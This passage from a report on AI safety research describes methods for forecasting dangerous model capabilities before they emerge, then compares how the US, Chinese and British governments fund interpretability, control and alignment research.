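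Timing also matters for the Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines, because the warning must come before the dangerous ability. Barez and colleagues describe two forecasting methods that don't require fully understanding a model. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. Jones and colleagues estimated the risk of rare harmful answers from a small sample of requests, extrapolating to as many as a thousand times more requests, for instance from 10,000 to 10 million.

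Both methods rely on measured patterns that might not hold for a new kind of model. Signals from inside a model could give more warning, since some mechanisms form before the behaviour they support. But in nearly all the evidence, researchers found the signal after training and then looked for it in saved copies of the model. Nor has anyone yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. These signals are therefore largely untested as a way to decide when to stop training.

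### Where public money goes

Barez and colleagues consider how to divide resources among their six orientations an open, non-technical problem. Governments still have to divide their budgets, and several support theory and methods together.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that DARPA, the defence research agency, lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It also recommends making fundamental advances in these three areas a priority in the national research strategy, and holding a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses. The plan sets no budget for these measures.

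The National Natural Science Foundation of China has called for proposals since 2022 under a research programme on explainable and general methods for next-generation AI. The programme covers the basic principles of deep learning, new methods, and applications in science. This is close to what Zhang Bo asked for, except that the foundation funds all three at once instead of waiting for the principles to be worked out first.

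Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its topics include complexity theory, learning theory and game theory as well as interpretability, and it offers researchers computing power for experiments. ARIA's £59 million programme on guaranteed safety is almost four times as large. Much of ARIA's money now goes to practical tools and cybersecurity, so the totals don't show how much each programme spends on theory.
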